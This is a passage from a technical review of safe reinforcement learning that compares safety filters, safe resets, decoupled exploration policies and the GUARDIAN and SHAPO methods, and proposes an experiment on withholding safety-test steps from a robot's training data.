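With filtering and safe resets, the learner reached 80% of its final return ten times faster than under standard training. It passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 2.5 times fewer environment steps. With all three changes, violations fell from 82.8% of training steps to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers softened the constraints so that the filter could always compute an answer.

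Part of the speed gain comes from safe resets. In the ablation, they considerably improved convergence and the final return, probably because the learner spent less time in states it couldn't recover from. Filtering brought violations close to zero, especially when combined with safe resets. Penalties also reduced violations, made the flight smoother, and raised the return when their weight was suitable.

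The standard learner was also a weak comparison, because nothing in its reward discouraged violations. Compared with the fastest version that had a penalty for violations, the best filtered version reached 80% of its final return seven times sooner and needed 1.8 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. The highest final returns were close, at 214 with the changes and 210 without, each varying by about 14, so the advantage was mostly in speed and safety during training.

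The version with all three changes needed fewer steps than standard training, but each step took about five times as long (about 11.6 milliseconds, compared with 2.3). It reached a return of 200 in 40% of the steps, which still took twice as much computing time as standard training. It reached the 80% mark in a tenth of the steps, which took half as much.

The extra computation matters less when the environment is slow. In a more detailed simulation, used to prepare policies for a physical drone, the times were about 16.4 and 14.4 milliseconds. A physical quadrotor that receives 50 commands a second already takes 20 milliseconds per step, so a fast enough filter may add no delay.

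The faster training could also leave the policy dependent on the filter. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy earned a return of 214 with the filter on and only 31 with it off. With a weight of 10, it earned about 211 either way, less than 2% below its best return, but it still broke the constraints when the filter was off.

The learner in these experiments trained on the action it proposed at every step, even when the filter corrected that action. Dropping the corrected steps would probably have left it with very little data early on. The unfiltered learner broke the constraints on most of its training steps, so an untrained policy must often propose actions that the filter would change. This loss of data is a strong practical reason to keep corrected steps in the updates when the filter will remain in place. It applies much less to tests that make up a small, planned share of the data.

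### Separate policies that share their data

Training for safety in a separate phase can also slow learning, as the reward-free bounds and the early-stopping results showed. Some researchers instead train separate policies on the same experience. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents DEEP, in which one policy receives only the task reward and another receives only a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Both learn off-policy from one replay buffer.

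Separating the two policies lets the task policy perform well before exploration has finished, because the bonus never enters its objective. It also lets the exploration policy change quickly as the bonus changes, since that policy doesn't have to converge to an optimal one. If a single policy were trained on both the task reward and the bonus, every change in the bonus would disturb its behaviour on the task.

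*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) uses an exploration policy trained on the task reward plus a bonus, and a separate exploitation policy trained on the task reward alone. The exploitation policy learns from data that the exploration policy collected, so it needs an off-policy algorithm. If the exploratory steps were left out, it would have nothing to learn from.

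Both designs keep the bonus out of the task policy's reward but leave the exploratory steps in its data. On the dock, a testing policy could receive a bonus for narrowing down where the wheels slip, while the task policy's critic trains on the same steps using only the delivery reward. This may be enough for a designer who mainly worries that the bonus will change the robot's priorities.

The approach suits SAC or Q-learning but not ordinary PPO. Sharing data also doesn't remove the instability that can arise when most of the data comes from another policy. These designs explore to find reward and have no separate safety constraint, so they are better evidence for sharing data in general than for sharing data from safety tests.

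### Ablations that change something else

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the question because it separates task learning from safety enforcement. The learner proposes actions freely, and a "Guardian" projects each one onto the nearest action that satisfies a known safety rule. The learner stores only the executed action. A "guarded backup" also excludes unsafe actions from the value target, so the learner's value estimates don't depend on future actions the Guardian would block.

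They tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows 100,000 environment steps per game, so a higher score means the agent learned more from the same number of steps. The agent also trained on existing recordings. The ablation covered six of the games, and the table shows three of them.

| Version | Breakout | Qbert | CrazyClimber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 562 | 17,464 | 124,632 |
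| Without the guarded backup | 416 | 13,478 | 108,962 |
| Without the Guardian | 434 | 13,867 | 102,264 |

In Breakout and Qbert, removing only the guarded backup hurt performance slightly more than removing the Guardian. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a value target that matches how the agent will behave. The value target also caused Sarsa's distortion in the route example.

These results call for some caution. The ablation table gives no measure of spread, and scores for the full method differ between tables, with 7,245 on Seaquest in one and 3,062 in another. The ablation also doesn't include a version that keeps the Guardian but drops the overridden steps. Because the rule is known in advance, the agent never takes an action to learn the constraint.

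*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how strongly the learner responds to rare actions. It computes the ordinary policy gradient, then moves the policy's parameters a short way in the direction that worsens performance. It computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original policy. This makes the update more cautious where a small change in the policy could do a lot of harm.

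For a policy that chooses one number from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the effect has a simple form. Let a be the action's distance above the mean, and let A be its advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy's average. The ordinary gradient on the mean is A · a. The new one is

A · Δ · exp((a² − Δ²)/2),

where Δ is a − ρ if A is negative and a + ρ if A is positive, and ρ sets the size of the first move. With ρ = 0.1, an action 3 standard deviations from the mean has about 30% more influence if it went badly and 24% less if it went well. An action 1 standard deviation away has almost the same influence as before.

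The method therefore gives extra weight to a rare action with a bad outcome, whereas withholding would give the action no weight if it came from a test. The formula also assumes the task policy chose the action. If the update included the robot's forced tests, a test that ended in a slip could push the task policy away from the slope more strongly than an ordinary policy gradient would.

Mani and colleagues added the method to existing safe-learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, with five runs each, and it improved safety, return or both. Each update needs a second gradient computation but no extra environment steps. Their ablations compare ways of moving the parameters and show that the change matters more for the policy than for the critic. All versions use the full data, so the ablations don't measure the effect of leaving any out.

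### The missing experiment

Without a direct comparison, nobody knows what withholding deliberate safety tests costs, or saves, in learning speed. A researcher could adapt Daneshmand and colleagues' paired design by replacing the recovery policy with a rule that starts a safety test at random on a known share of steps. Four versions would separate the main effects:

1. The task policy learns from every step, with no correction.
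2. The task policy learns from every step except the tests, and bootstraps where a test begins.
3. The task policy learns from every step, with importance weights.
4. The task policy learns from a random sample of all steps, tests included, that is the same size as the data in the second version.

Withholding removes the tests and also reduces the amount of data, so the fourth version is needed to separate the two effects. The second and fourth versions have the same number of steps, so any difference between them would come from the tests themselves. A difference between the first and fourth would show how much having less data slows learning.

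In the first round, all four versions should use the same fixed testing rule. If the rule depended on a constraint model that was still learning, each task policy would visit different places, produce different tests and end up with a different constraint model. A second round could let the constraint model learn as usual, to show whether withholding leads the robot to visit the slope more often and learn its limit sooner. That benefit could not be measured in the first round.

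The researcher should run both PPO and an off-policy learner such as SAC, since the uncorrected version is likely to fail badly only with PPO. The SAC runs could omit the third version, because SAC doesn't need the weights. It would also be useful to compare test actions that the task policy often chooses with ones it almost never chooses. At a test rate of 30%, withholding should need about 30% more steps than weighting in the two-action example, but only 1% more when the task policy would choose the test action 1% of the time.

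The main measure would be the number of environment steps, including tests, that each version needs to reach a fixed return. The researcher should measure return both with the tests off and with them on, because a policy can do better in one condition and worse in the other. The researcher should also record computing time and violations separately. Ten runs per version may not be enough to detect a 1.3-fold difference, since ten runs on Ant left the effect of including the recovery steps unclear.
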